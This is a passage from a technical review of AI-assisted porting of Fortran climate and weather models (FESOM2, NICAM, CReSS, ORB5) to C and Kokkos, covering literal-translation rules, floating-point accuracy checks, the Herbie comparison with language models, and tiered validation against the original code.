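The most important instruction in the FESOM2 port told the agent to translate literally, one line at a time, with no simplifications, approximations or improvements. The agent could depart from the original only by numbering array elements from zero instead of one, adapting the memory layout of arrays, and passing shared data explicitly between functions.

The lead author's earlier, failed port had included "improvements" such as these:

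- **Seawater density:** the amount by which heat and salt change the density of seawater varies with conditions. The new code used a straight-line approximation, which broke the calculated depth of the well-mixed layer at the surface.
- **Vertical mixing:** the original looked up some values in a table. The new code calculated them from a formula and got the wrong magnitudes.
- **Cell sizes:** the new code divided by a ratio of volumes where it should have multiplied by a ratio of areas. The outline of the model's mesh then showed up in quantities that the water carries, such as heat and salt.

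Each of them led to a long search for the cause. A straight-line approximation might be reasonable in a new ocean model, but in a translation it spoils the comparison, because the team can no longer tell a deliberate approximation from a mistake. Under the literal rule, any difference beyond rounding is a fault in the port. For example, when the new model became unstable at a time step of 30 minutes, the team knew the physics was not the cause, because the Fortran was stable at the same step.

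The team later required the agent to quote the file, the line number and the value on that line whenever it claimed that the Fortran used a certain constant. The agent was not allowed to give the value from memory, round it or take it from a comment. It had earlier reported a constant from a comment that was wrong, and the resulting instability stayed hidden for several sessions. The rule also makes review quicker, since anyone can look up a file and line in seconds.

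A literal translation copies the original's faults. If the Fortran code has a wrong sign, a perfect port has it too, and comparing the two programs will not reveal it. Anyone who wants to correct the sign should do so in a separate change after the team has accepted the port.

Even the successful port did not follow the rule completely. The team deliberately redesigned the code that writes output files, and early versions simplified two pieces of physics. They used a simpler method for carrying heat and salt along with the currents, which blurred sharp fronts and distorted the salinity near river mouths. They also put all the sun's heat into the top layer, when some should have reached deeper water, so the surface was too warm and the layers below were too cold. The team traced both errors by comparing the port with the Fortran, then replaced the simplifications with faithful translations.

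Another approach is to give the agent more freedom and test each function against the original. Koldunov and colleagues consider this impractical for many scientific programs, because the functions depend on data that other parts of the program set up. Lahlou and colleagues' land-surface port gives this view some support. They built standalone tests for 32 subroutines in 10 of the model's 102 modules, and could check the subroutines most dependent on the rest of the code only by running the whole model. For NICAM, Ren and colleagues saved real inputs and outputs from the running Fortran and fed the same inputs to the translated routines. This makes many more functions testable, but it hides faults in the code that prepares the inputs, so the unit tests did not catch NICAM's missing surface-temperature step.

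### What a mechanical translation involves

Suppose a model stores the water temperature in three layers at three places. At the first place the temperatures are 20, 15 and 10 degrees, at the second 19, 14 and 9, and at the third 18, 13 and 8. The program reserves four slots for each place, because three layers have four boundaries and it uses the same array size for both. The fourth slot holds zero. This Fortran loop calculates the change from each layer to the next:

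```fortran
real(8) :: t(4,3), d(2,3)
do n = 1, 3
  do k = 1, 2
    d(k,n) = t(k+1,n) - t(k,n)
  end do
end do
```

Fortran numbers elements from 1 and stores a table column by column (column-major order), so the temperatures lie in memory as 20, 15, 10, 0, 19, 14, 9, 0, 18, 13, 8, 0. C numbers elements from 0 and stores a table row by row (row-major order). To keep every number in the same place, the translation has to reverse the two subscripts as well as start counting from zero:

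```c
double t[3][4], d[3][2];
for (int n = 0; n < 3; n++)
  for (int k = 0; k < 2; k++)
    d[n][k] = t[n][k+1] - t[n][k];
```

Large programs often treat such a table as one long list and calculate each position themselves. Element `t[n][k]` then becomes `t[4*n + k]`. A plausible mistake is to write 3 instead of 4, since there are three layers:

```c
d[2*n + k] = t[3*n + k + 1] - t[3*n + k];
```

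| Place | Correct changes (degrees) | With 3 instead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |
| Second | −5, −5 | +19, −5 |
| Third | −5, −5 | −9, +18 |

The faulty version compiles and never reads outside the table. It is also correct at the first location, so a test with a single column of water passes.

The FESOM2 port had this fault for a time. It made a calculated slope about a thousand times too large, and salinity reached about 60 units in the first time step, when seawater is normally around 35. The team then made it a rule to take the spacing from the array's declared size, never from the loop's range.

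Some teams leave less of this work to the agent. Linck and colleagues had an ordinary program read the Fortran declarations and generate the code that rearranges arrays, so they could test the rearranging separately from the science. Ren and colleagues used a Kokkos setting that keeps Fortran's storage order, so only the numbering had to change. Fortran arrays can also start at any number, such as −2, so for each ORB5 routine Sadr and colleagues had the agent write a note matching the old array positions to the new ones, along with a list of numerical risks.

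### Translating in one step or two

The FESOM2 team translated the Fortran into C first because moving directly to Kokkos can introduce mistakes in the calculation and mistakes in dividing it among threads at the same time. The C version has no threads, so the team could check the calculation by itself. The C and C++ versions could also share a compiler and do the same arithmetic in the same order, so the team could require them to match in every stored digit on an ordinary processor, which was not achievable between Fortran and C. C may also suit the agent better, since language models are trained on far more C than Fortran, though nobody tested whether that helped here. The drawback was having another 20,000-line program to build, check, document and maintain.

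Ren and colleagues translated NICAM directly from Fortran to C++ with Kokkos. Their Fortran already ran on GPUs using directives, special comments that mark the loops a compiler can run in parallel, so the agent did not have to work out the parallel structure from scratch. The team started with the motion of dry air alone, then added seven physics packages such as clouds and radiation. The new code kept the broad organisation of the old, which made the two easier to compare, although the agent's shortened variable names hindered this. The agent also tried to reproduce some directives that contained memory instructions for Fujitsu processors, and the team had to remove them.

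ORB5X is also a direct translation, but Sadr and colleagues ordered their tests to separate the kinds of fault. They first ran each change as one process on an ordinary processor, which exposes mistakes in the calculation. They then ran it as several processes, which adds communication, and on a GPU, which adds threads and a separate memory. The last test used several GPUs together. They kept each C++ file beside its Fortran original, and many comments cite the Fortran lines the code came from, so a reviewer can compare the two. In three test cases, the electric and magnetic fields agreed with those from the original almost to machine precision.

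Kokkos code can run on an ordinary processor, so a direct translation from Fortran to Kokkos can serve some of the purposes of FESOM2's C version, but it does not provide a second copy of the calculation to compare against. If the agent mistypes a coefficient while moving a kernel from C to Kokkos, an exact comparison with the C version reveals the error immediately. In a direct translation, the same error can be detected only if it is large enough to distinguish from the rounding differences between Fortran and C++.

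Hoshino and colleagues kept the roughly 260,000 lines of CReSS in Fortran instead of translating them, and had the agent add GPU directives to the 162 parallel sections that their typhoon simulation used. Keeping the same language avoids mistakes in converting array numbering or storage order, but CReSS still depends on Fortran compilers and programmers.

No controlled study has compared these routes. The ports differ in the program, the team, the language model and the tests, so their success does not show which route is best. Koldunov and colleagues propose translating the same model by several routes, with several language models and identical tests. The evidence for the literal rule is limited in the same way, since it comes mainly from one failed attempt and one successful one, and the lead author knew much more about the pitfalls the second time.

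### Five simulated years

Koldunov and colleagues tested the C version by running it and the Fortran version over 1958 to 1962 with the same weather. In the five-year averages, the root-mean-square difference across the ocean was 0.006 °C for sea-surface temperature and 0.002 units for salinity. The surface cooled by about 0.13 °C in both versions, and their trends differed by less than 0.001 °C. Below 700 metres, the differences in temperature and salinity were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

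Sea ice velocity agreed less well, with a correlation of only about 0.92 with the Fortran version, although the total area and volume of ice tracked the original. In a one-year comparison, the GPU version's ice velocity had a correlation of 0.9998 with the C version, so the gap must come from the step between Fortran and C. The cause could be a remaining fault or ice motion magnifying tiny rounding differences, but Koldunov and colleagues do not say which. The good temperature results do not rule out a fault, because water under ice stays close to its freezing point whichever way the ice drifts.

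Five years is also a short test for an ocean model. The deep ocean takes centuries to respond fully to changes at the surface, so close agreement there after five years is weak evidence that the results would stay close in a much longer simulation. The comparison also used a coarse mesh, with points 25 to 100 kilometres apart, whereas the argument for using GPUs depends on much finer ones.

The port cannot yet replace the original for production work. It cannot save its full state and resume later. Long simulations need this because supercomputers limit how long a job can run. The port also lacks some of the original's vertical-coordinate options and the extra physics packages for climate simulations that couple the ocean to an atmosphere. The team left most of these out when it chose a single configuration, and each one it adds will need its own comparison with the Fortran.

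## Checking the arithmetic

Comparing ported code with the original reveals an arithmetic fault only if the fault appears under the conditions the team tests, and new code has no original to compare against. Someone therefore has to check the arithmetic itself. A formula that is correct on paper can give a result with few correct digits after a single evaluation. A method that repeats a calculation thousands of times can also turn a tiny error into a large one, even if each evaluation is accurate.

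### Where the digits go

The quadratic formula gives the roots of ax² + bx + c = 0 as

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

With a = c = 1, as in the earlier example, and b = 100,000, the quantity under the root is 9,999,999,996, which the computer stores exactly. Its square root is about 99,999.99998. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 100,000 are about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ apart, so the computer rounds the square root, here by about 7 × 10⁻¹². That error is negligible relative to 100,000, but the formula then adds −100,000, which leaves about −0.00002. Relative to this much smaller number, the error is about one part in three million. After halving, the program returns −0.0000100000034. The correct root is −0.000010000000001, so only about seven of the usual sixteen digits are right.

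The subtraction is exact here, but it removes the leading digits that the two numbers share, and the remaining digits contain the rounding error from the square root. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation.

The cure is to avoid the subtraction. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by −b − √(b² − 4ac) gives the same root in another form:

x = 2c / (−b − √(b² − 4ac))

For positive b, the denominator now adds two numbers of the same sign. With b = 100,000 it is −199,999.99998, and the root is correct to nearly the last stored digit. For negative b, the other root is the one that can lose accuracy, so a carefully written routine chooses its formula according to the sign of b. That branch looks unnecessary, but removing it brings the error back.

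Changing the order of addition can also change far more than the last digit of the result. For example, a computer that adds 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in that order gets 0, because 64-bit floating-point numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart and 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. If it adds 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶ first, it gets the correct sum, 1.

In a parallel program, the order of additions depends on how the work is divided. Koldunov and colleagues could get identical digits from two runs of their ocean model only when both used the same number of processes, partly because dividing the mesh differently changes the order in which the sea surface solver adds up its global sums. Their GPU version also differed because a GPU can multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. These differences normally affect only the last digits. If reordering a sum changes it much more than that, the sum probably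 mixes numbers of very different sizes or has terms that nearly cancel, and a reviewer should find out why.

### Language models against Herbie

Herbie is a program that searches for algebraically equivalent forms of an expression and keeps those that lose the fewest digits. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with four language models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-4o mini and the small model Phi4. They built 2,037 expressions by substituting Herbie's own test expressions into one another, so that a model could not just recall a published answer. They evaluated each expression on at least 256 inputs, in both ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 256-bit arithmetic, and counted how many bits of the 64-bit result were wrong.

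Herbie improved 93.7 percent of the expressions and the models improved 67.2 percent. The second figure pools all four models, counting an expression if any of them improved it. Separately, and without feedback on earlier attempts, they did much worse:

| | Expressions improved | Rewrites that failed the check for unchanged meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.5% | 47.8% |
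| Phi4 | 13.5% | 85.7% |

The paper's headline figure, that models changed the meaning in "over 46%" of cases, is therefore the strongest model's result. The other models did worse, and GPT-4o mini failed the check about 77 percent of the time. Showing each model its earlier results in a loop helped Phi4 a little and had no effect on Opus.

The models also failed in different ways. Opus almost never lost a variable, but in about 16 percent of its rewrites it deleted all of an expression's conditions, merging cases that the original kept apart. Phi4 more often kept an expression's structure but changed its values. In one example it replaced y³ with the absolute value of y³, which is wrong whenever y is negative. In about a fifth of cases, its rewrite no longer worked for some inputs that the original accepted.

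Some of those rejections may be mistaken. The check treats a gap of more than four neighbouring floating-point numbers as a real difference, and it recomputes the true answer at high precision when the gap is small. But a rewrite that repairs a badly wrong formula should differ from it by a large gap, as the two forms of the quadratic root above would. Most of the rejections still look justified, because the rejected rewrites had an average accuracy of 72.3 percent, against 86.2 percent for the original expressions and 92.8 percent for the rewrites that passed.

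The models did best on the expressions that Herbie failed to improve. At least one model improved 79 of these 129 expressions, or 61.2 percent. Most of the 79 needed a single textbook identity that Herbie's rules do not contain. One case contained the expression (1 − cos u)/u². For u = 10⁻⁸, the cosine is so close to 1 that the computer stores exactly 1, and the expression comes out as 0 instead of 0.5. Opus replaced 1 − cos u with 2 sin²(u/2), an equal expression with no subtraction. This reduced the average error of the whole expression from 4.5 bits to 2.6. Herbie kept the subtraction, approximated the formula for u with polynomials, and raised the error to 15.3 bits. On another 489 expressions, Herbie and a model both improved the original, but the model improved it more.

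The models did worst on expressions with long constants. Herbie improved 88.1 percent of the 277 expressions that contained one, while Opus improved about 20 percent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how models read numbers. GPT-OSS, for instance, splits the constant −59.9633501014107895267 into a dozen fragments and must reproduce every one for the rewrite to keep its value. Herbie treats the constant as a number and leaves it unchanged.

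Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models should propose rewrites and tools such as Herbie should check and refine them. They did not test this combination, but their figures give an upper limit on the gain. Adding the models' 79 successes to Herbie's would raise the share of improved expressions from 93.7 to about 97.5 percent, provided that rewrites that changed the meaning were reliably rejected.

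The percentages are also a poor guide to how often a model would damage a real program. The test expressions are artificial and contain 76 operations on average, and many of their variables can take any value a 64-bit floating-point number can hold, up to about 10³⁰⁸. An expression that fails somewhere in that range may still be accurate for sea temperatures, which stay between about −2 and 35 °C.

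### A wrong constant in the time step

A program that steps through time can fail even when the arithmetic in every formula is correct. The most time-consuming fault in the FESOM2 port was one wrong constant, 10⁻⁹ where the Fortran had 0.1. The model ran normally for about 110 simulated days before the central Arctic became unstable, and this happened only at the production time step of 1,800 seconds. A code comment also gave the wrong value, which hid the cause for several working sessions.

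The constant belongs to the Adams–Bashforth method, which an ocean model can use to estimate how fast each current will be changing, on average, over the next time step. The method extrapolates from the present rate of change and the previous one. If the rate was 4 a step ago and is 6 now, the estimate for the middle of the coming step is 3/2 × 6 − 1/2 × 4 = 7. FESOM2's *Temporal discretization* adds a small offset ε for stability, making the weights 3/2 + ε and −(1/2 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the estimate becomes 7.2. FESOM2 uses this method for the terms that describe how currents carry momentum and how the Earth's rotation deflects them.

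According to *Explicit time-stepping*, in the manual of another ocean model, MITgcm, setting ε = 0 makes the estimate more accurate but leaves the method "weakly unstable for oscillatory terms".

A simple case shows how weak the instability is and why it takes so long to appear. (It is an illustration, not Koldunov and colleagues' own analysis.) With no wind, friction or slope in the sea surface, the Earth's rotation turns a current steadily round in a circle without changing its speed. Write the current as a complex number u, with the eastward speed as the real part and the northward speed as the imaginary part. Then

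u′ = iωu

where ω is the angle, in radians, through which the current turns each second. Let α = ωΔt be the angle it turns in one time step. The method calculates

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + iα[(3/2 + ε)uₙ − (1/2 + ε)uₙ₋₁]

Now suppose that each step multiplies u by the same factor λ. Substituting uₙ = λⁿ gives a quadratic equation:

λ² − [1 + iα(3/2 + ε)]λ + iα(1/2 + ε) = 0

One of its roots is small and dies out within a few steps. The other is close to 1, and its size |λ| determines what happens to the current's speed. It should be exactly 1. For small α the root is approximately 1 + iα − (1/2 + ε)α², which has the size

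|λ| ≈ 1 − εα²

With ε = 0.1, then, the speed falls slightly at each step. With ε = 10⁻⁹ this term all but disappears and the next one takes over:

|λ| ≈ 1 + α⁴/4

With α = 0.2 and a step of 1,800 seconds, the current turns a full circle in about 16 hours, and 110 days contain 5,280 steps. Each step increases the speed by a fraction of about α⁴/4 = 0.0004, so over 110 days the speed grows about eightfold (1.0004⁵²⁸⁰ ≈ 8). Solving the quadratic exactly gives a factor of 1.000434 per step and almost tenfold growth. With the correct offset, the exact factor is 0.9963, and the speed halves every four days.

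At a quarter of the time step, α is 0.05 and the growth per step is 256 times smaller, but there are only four times as many steps, so the current gains about 3 percent over the same 110 days. The team's early runs used steps of 500 seconds, where the gain would be less than 5 percent. One of their early tests required a thousand short steps without instability, and the wrong constant would have added about 0.2 percent in a thousand steps of 500 seconds.

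The same calculation may help explain why the trouble appeared in the Arctic. The Earth's rotation turns currents fastest at the poles, where a full circle takes about 12 hours and α at the production step is 0.26 instead of 0.2. Because growth depends on the fourth power of α, the growth factor there over 110 days is more than a thousand. A real ocean also has friction, sea ice and wind, so the calculation does not predict the day the model would fail.

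More digits would not have helped, because each step would still multiply the speed by 1.000434 even in 256-bit arithmetic. Herbie would have found nothing to repair either, because the computer evaluates the faulty formula accurately.

The value 10⁻⁹ doesn't look wrong either, because programmers often add a tiny number like that to a formula to prevent division by zero. The offset also varies between programs; fridom, another modelling framework, has a default of 0.01. A reviewer might naturally check that the two weights add up to 1, since otherwise the method would misjudge even a constant rate. That check would not reveal this fault, because the offset cancels in the sum whatever its value.

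The team responded by requiring the agent to quote constants from the code itself, as described earlier. They also began validating with runs of one to two simulated years at production settings, instead of relying on short runs with a short step.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong number

The program with the FESOM2 fault still compiled and ran, and more of models' failures may be like that as they get better at writing code. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, asked five models to write quantum solvers, programs that use quantum algorithms to calculate quantities such as the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule. They ran each program and compared its result with a trusted conventional solver's. If the results disagreed, they gave the model its own output and let it try again, up to ten times.

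Retrying helped a lot with the easier problems. For a chain of interacting spins, the AI models' success rate rose from 29.5 percent on the first attempt to 88 percent within ten. For the hardest problem, a model of strongly interacting electrons, the rate rose only from 0 to 2.8 percent.

In four of the five problem families, the strongest model, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, failed most often by writing a program that finished but returned the wrong number. On the electron problem, it mostly failed by running out of time. It rarely wrote code that would not run. Weaker models more often misused software libraries or produced invalid code. Part of that gap is superficial, since many of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures came from adding explanations to the code against the prompt's instructions.

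Baresi and colleagues report the causes as shares of each model's failures. A reviewer would also want to know how many wrong numbers there were. Multiplying the shares by the number of failed attempts gives these counts for two of the problem families, each out of 800 attempts:

| Model | Particle-physics simulation: failures | Of these, wrong numbers | Hydrogen molecule: failures | Of these, wrong numbers |
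|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 670 | 478 | 43 | 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 742 | 244 | 712 | 621 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 786 | 61 | 791 | 439 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 784 | 90 | 670 | 355 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 800 | 3 | 793 | 22 |

On the hydrogen molecule, wrong numbers made up a larger share of failures for GPT-5.2 than for any other model, but it produced far fewer of them than most of the others. On the particle-physics problem, it produced the most wrong numbers of any model. A better model seems to make fewer silent errors on problems within its ability. On harder problems, it may produce wrong answers that only a comparison reveals instead of crashes that anyone can see.

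The study's "wrong number" category covers both lost digits and mistakes in translating the physics into a quantum algorithm, without separating them.

Telling the models the correct answer made no significant difference to their success. Baresi and colleagues infer that developers without a reference result may still get correct programs after a few attempts. That goes too far, because even when they hid the correct answer from the model, they used it to decide whether to ask for another attempt, and a developer without a reference result would not know when to stop.

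### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer can start by searching the code for calculations that tend to lose precision. The obvious ones are subtractions of nearly equal quantities, such as a variance calculated as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Others are 1 − cos u for small u, the logarithm of a number close to 1, division by something that can approach zero, and long sums of numbers that differ greatly in size. If the code was translated from another program, every constant and branch is worth comparing with the original, since models are prone to altering constants and deleting branches.

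The next step is to run the suspicious routines at higher precision, with the same inputs, and see how many digits agree. The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Nguyen and colleagues also tested ways of finding inputs that cause large errors in 21 routines from mathematical libraries. Random inputs revealed no error in eight of them. For three of those eight, which all add up numbers, a search tool called FPGen found inputs with an error as large as the answer. Language models are useful here because a bad suggestion wastes only one run. Between them, the four models found the largest error in nine routines, FPGen did in nine others, and they were about equal in the remaining three. The models did better on long statistical formulas, and FPGen on simple operations such as multiplying a matrix by a vector.

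Comparing intermediate results as well as final ones can reveal errors that cancel by luck. In one of the summation tests, the final answer was correct to about twelve digits even though an intermediate step had an error as large as the value itself.

If a formula loses digits, the reviewer can give it to Herbie and to a language model, along with the range of values each variable takes in practice. The reviewer then needs to compare any rewrite with the original formula at high precision across that range, including points on either side of every branch. If the code is a literal translation, the rewrite, like any other correction, has to wait until the team has accepted the port.

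Changing the inputs slightly shows whether the formula or the problem itself causes a loss of accuracy. In the quadratic with b = 100,000, changing b by one part in 10¹⁶ changes the small root by about one part in 10¹⁶. The root is therefore well determined, and a better formula can recover the lost digits. By contrast, the roots of x² − 2x + 1 = 0 are both 1, and lowering the last coefficient by 10⁻¹⁶ moves them to 1 ± 10⁻⁸. If the coefficients come from measurements, no change of formula will make those roots reliable. Whole climate models magnify small changes for other reasons, so this test suits single routines better than long simulations.

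The tools cannot determine what range a variable takes in the real world, how many digits the scientific question needs, or whether a constant is a safeguard against division by zero or part of a numerical method. Someone who knows the method has to supply this information. To check the time step, they also need to know the method's limits. According to MITgcm's manual, the second-order Adams–Bashforth method with an offset is stable for oscillations only up to α = 0.50, and the third-order version up to 0.72. A larger offset damps more strongly but makes the estimate less accurate, so a reviewer cannot simply ask for a larger one.

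Knowing the method can also make a test much shorter. Someone who understood the offset's purpose could have started the ocean model with a single current, turned off the wind and friction, kept the sea surface flat, and run the model at the production time step to watch the current turn. For α = 0.2, the current should have slowed to roughly 70 percent of its initial speed after 100 steps, or about two simulated days. With the offset at 10⁻⁹, it would have been moving a few percent faster than at the start.

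## Judging whether a new version agrees with the old one

Two correct versions of a program can differ in their last digits, so a team needs a rule for how much difference to accept. It should set the rule before it sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a difference is small enough. The ports of FESOM2, CReSS and NICAM relied on four kinds of rule, listed here from the strictest to the loosest:

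| Rule | What has to agree | Where it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-identity | Every stored digit | Same compiler, same arithmetic in the same order | Settings and inputs outside the test |
| Tolerance per routine | Each output of one routine, to within a set amount | New language, compiler or processor | Faults between routines, and states that nobody tested |
| Long-run statistics | Averages, trends and patterns over months or years | Runs too long for individual values to match | Faults smaller than the model's natural variation |
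| Ensembles | The spread of results from many slightly different runs | Chaotic models, when the team needs to know how much variation is normal | Faults that take longer to appear than the runs last |

### When every digit should match

Requiring bit-identical output is right when both versions do the same arithmetic in the same order. Any difference is then a fault, and nobody has to judge whether it is large enough to matter. Ocean modellers have long worked this way. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) reports that the developers of MITgcm and several similar models compare new versions with stored reference output and put great weight on bit-for-bit matches.

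The European weather centre ECMWF writes its forecast model to give identical results even when the number of processes or threads changes. *Batch 1* (2019), which documents a set of small test programs for weather and climate computing, explains that this requires cautious compiler settings and that ECMWF accepts the resulting loss of speed.

Many harmless changes make bit-identical results impossible. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists a new machine, a new compiler version, a new software library and a formula rearranged into a mathematically equal one. A bug also changes the digits, so a team can't tell from a mismatch alone whether a bug or a harmless change caused it.

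Chaos then makes the mismatch grow. If two runs of a weather model start with temperatures that differ only in the last digit, they will have storms in different places a few weeks later. Comparing them point by point is useless by then, even though both may describe the same climate equally well.

### FESOM2's tiers

In the FESOM2 port, only the step from C to Kokkos could meet the demand for identical digits. Koldunov and colleagues checked that step in tiers, starting with single kernels. Whenever the agent rewrote a kernel in Kokkos, the team left the C version of the same kernel, its "twin", in the program. With the check switched on, the running model does the following at every call:

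1. It runs the new kernel and saves the output.
2. It runs the C twin on the same model state.
3. It records the largest difference between the two outputs.
4. It puts the new kernel's output back and carries on.

On an ordinary processor with a single thread, the largest difference has to be zero. Both kernels start from the same state, so a mismatch must come from the kernel itself and not from an error earlier in the model. The twin has its own copy of every constant, so the check covers those too. Because the check leaves the simulation unchanged, the team could keep it on throughout a production run.

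The next tier covered the whole model. The Kokkos version ran for a simulated year, or 17,280 time steps, on 256 processes, and every field in 13 monthly snapshots had to match the C version byte for byte. When the model used several threads per process, kernels that treat each point separately still had to match exactly. The few kernels that add numbers across threads could differ by about 10⁻¹² per step.

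This result let the team reuse its earlier five-year comparison between the C and Fortran versions. If the Kokkos version produces the same bytes as the C version, it agrees with the Fortran equally well. However, the team showed that the bytes match for only one year of one configuration, so code that first runs in the third year could still produce different output.

A GPU version's results cannot match the old version's digit for digit, so the team first measured the harmless difference caused by rounding. It was steady at about 0.001 per time step for temperature and 0.0001 for velocity, which is large for rounding. Moving only the seawater density calculation to the GPU changed the density by about 3 × 10⁻¹², so other parts of the model must greatly magnify the difference. The comparison would miss a real fault whose effect is smaller than this magnified rounding.

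The team then set a limit on the difference allowed in each field. Before every commit (a saved change to the code), the GPU version had to run for 20 time steps without exceeding any of these limits. Real bugs produced differences about a thousand times larger than the harmless ones, which made them easy to recognise.

The 20-step test had to use the realistic ocean with active sea ice, because an easier test had missed a bug. A GPU has its own memory, and one routine on the ordinary processor was still reading an out-of-date copy of the water's velocity. The error didn't show up for several commits on the small mesh the team used for quick tests, because that velocity mattered only where there was ice. On the realistic mesh, the difference grew to about 0.4, compared with a normal level of 0.001.

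In the last tier, the team compared runs of the GPU version lasting a year or more with both the C and Fortran versions. After one year, the GPU version's sea-surface temperature averaged 0.0001 °C higher than the C version's.

A long-run comparison like this needs an estimate of how far apart two runs of the original Fortran would drift if they differed only in rounding. Koldunov and colleagues compared single runs, which do not provide one. That matters for the port's weakest result, the looser match in sea ice velocity between the C version and the Fortran. The GPU run provides a rough estimate because it differs from the C run only in rounding and in the order of additions, and after a year its ice velocity still matched the C version's almost perfectly. Magnified rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and some difference in the code or settings is more likely. The team could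 test this by running the Fortran twice, with a tiny change to the starting temperature the second time.

### Choosing a tolerance

When the language or compiler changes, a team can still compare routines one at a time if it allows small differences in their results. For NICAM, Ren and colleagues accepted a routine if its relative error was at most 10⁻¹³ or its absolute error at most 10⁻¹². Many routines agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. A few intermediate quantities magnified rounding errors too much to meet the standard. The team documented these exceptions and applied strict tolerances to the calculations that used them.

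The "or" in that rule deserves a reviewer's attention because it can let a faulty routine pass. The rule needs an absolute limit, since relative error is meaningless when the right answer is zero. But if a quantity is always smaller than 10⁻¹², such as the concentration of a very rare gas, a routine could return zero every time and pass.

Tolerances like these are round numbers that somebody judged to be reasonable. Linck and colleagues instead measured how much the original disagrees with itself. They built the same Fortran rain scheme in 22 ways, using four makers' compilers, various optimisation settings and both ordinary processors and a GPU. Given identical inputs, the 22 builds produced 15 different sets of outputs. For each output variable v, the allowance is the largest difference at any grid point i between any two builds a and b:

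ε_v = max over a, b and i of |x_i(a) − x_i(b)|

A translation passed if, at every point, it differed from the reference Fortran by no more than the largest difference between the builds. For potential temperature, which is temperature corrected for pressure, the builds differed by up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ degrees and the worst of the four translations differed from the reference by up to 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Across all six output variables, the worst translation's largest difference was between 42 and 87 percent of the limit.

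The method measures the allowance instead of guessing it, but the team still has to judge which builds to include. The allowance is a maximum, so adding a build can only raise it, and a team that includes reckless compiler settings makes its own test easier to pass. Linck and colleagues point out that their allowance holds for one set of inputs, one call of the scheme and one machine, and that special values which trigger rarely used branches need separate tests.

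### CReSS and the five kernels

Testing a routine on its own requires realistic inputs. Random numbers would be a poor test of a weather model because temperature, moisture and cloud depend on each other. In August 2026, Hoshino and colleagues reported that, to test their GPU version of CReSS, they first used the original program to simulate a real typhoon over the western Pacific in September 2022. The simulation had about 100 million grid points and ran for 360 time steps (30 simulated minutes). For each of the 162 kernels the simulation used, they saved the inputs and outputs of the last call, when the storm had had the most time to develop.

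They first ran a standalone copy of each original kernel on the saved inputs and required it to reproduce the saved outputs. This showed that they had extracted the kernel and its data properly. Only then did they test the GPU version. If y is the saved value at a grid point and z is the new one, the error is

e = |z − y| / max(|y|, 10⁻²⁰)

and it had to be at most 10⁻⁵ at every point. CReSS ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which has only about seven significant digits, so this allows roughly a hundred times the gap between neighbouring numbers.

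Five kernels still exceeded the tolerance after the team had checked the GPU code for mistakes, each in a single value. In one, which calculates cloud cover, the saved value was exactly zero and the GPU's was 0.000000019. The difference is negligible, but the error formula divides it by 10⁻²⁰ and gives an error of 1.9 trillion. In another kernel, the GPU's exponential, logarithm and square root functions gave slightly different values from the CPU's, and subtracting nearly equal numbers magnified the difference.

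In the remaining three kernels, rounding changed which branch of the code ran. One of them applies a correction for latent heat wherever the temperature is at or below 233.16 kelvin, about −40 °C. At one point the two processors calculated neighbouring 32-bit numbers on either side of that condition:

| | Temperature (K) | At or below 233.16? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 233.16002 | No | Not applied |
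| GPU | 233.16000 | Yes | Applied |

The smallest possible difference in the temperature thus changed the output by the whole correction. No tolerance solves this problem, because one wide enough to accept the jump would also accept real faults at every other point.

A fault in the code could have produced the same pattern. If the agent had written "below" where the original has "at or below", the two conditions would disagree only where the temperature is exactly 233.16, and again perhaps one point in 100 million would differ by the whole correction. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to find the condition and compare the temperatures that went into it. Here the conditions were the same and the temperatures differed in the last digit, so the cause was rounding.

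Whether the difference matters is a separate, meteorological question. Real air behaves the same at 233.16000 and 233.16002 kelvin, so it matters little which side of the threshold the model puts it on. Elsewhere in a model, though, crossing a threshold at one point could have a larger effect. Hoshino and colleagues took all five cases to the developers of CReSS, who judged the differences acceptable for this typhoon simulation.

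The team then put the kernels back into the full model and compared its highest and lowest pressure disturbances with reference values from the developers. Both agreed to within 0.01 percent, as required. Two values are a limited check on 100 million points, but running the full model exposed a fault that the kernel tests had missed. The agent had left a branch out of one standalone kernel. That branch ran in the middle of the simulation but not at the last call, so the saved outputs were the same with or without it.

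Saving more calls would catch more such omissions, but one time step already produced over 400 gigabytes. The simulation also never used 225 of the program's 387 parallel sections, and the team left those unported. Hoshino and colleagues describe the result as a GPU port validated for one scenario.

### NICAM's missing step

The unit tests on data saved from the Fortran version were the first of NICAM's three tiers of testing. In the second, people compared the whole model with the Fortran version at each milestone, over runs of 30 or 60 time steps (15 or 30 simulated minutes). They checked the weather fields and the energy and mass budgets.

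After the physics packages had passed all their unit tests, one of these short runs showed a consistent error in the infrared radiation reaching the ground. The agent had not translated the start-up code that calculates the surface temperature before the model's first step. The unit tests had passed because they took the surface temperature from the saved data.

More unit tests of the same kind would not have helped. Somebody found the discrepancy in a half-hour run only by comparing the energy budget, and then had to trace a radiation error back to a missing temperature.

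### A hundred runs of each version

The third tier dealt with chaos. Ren and colleagues ran the Fortran version 100 times for ten simulated days, each time changing the starting temperatures by random amounts of at most 10⁻¹⁰ degrees. They ran the Kokkos version from the same 100 starting states. For each run, they summarised 59 quantities, such as global averages and parts of the energy budget, over the last five days. The spread among the Fortran runs shows how much each quantity varies when nothing is wrong.
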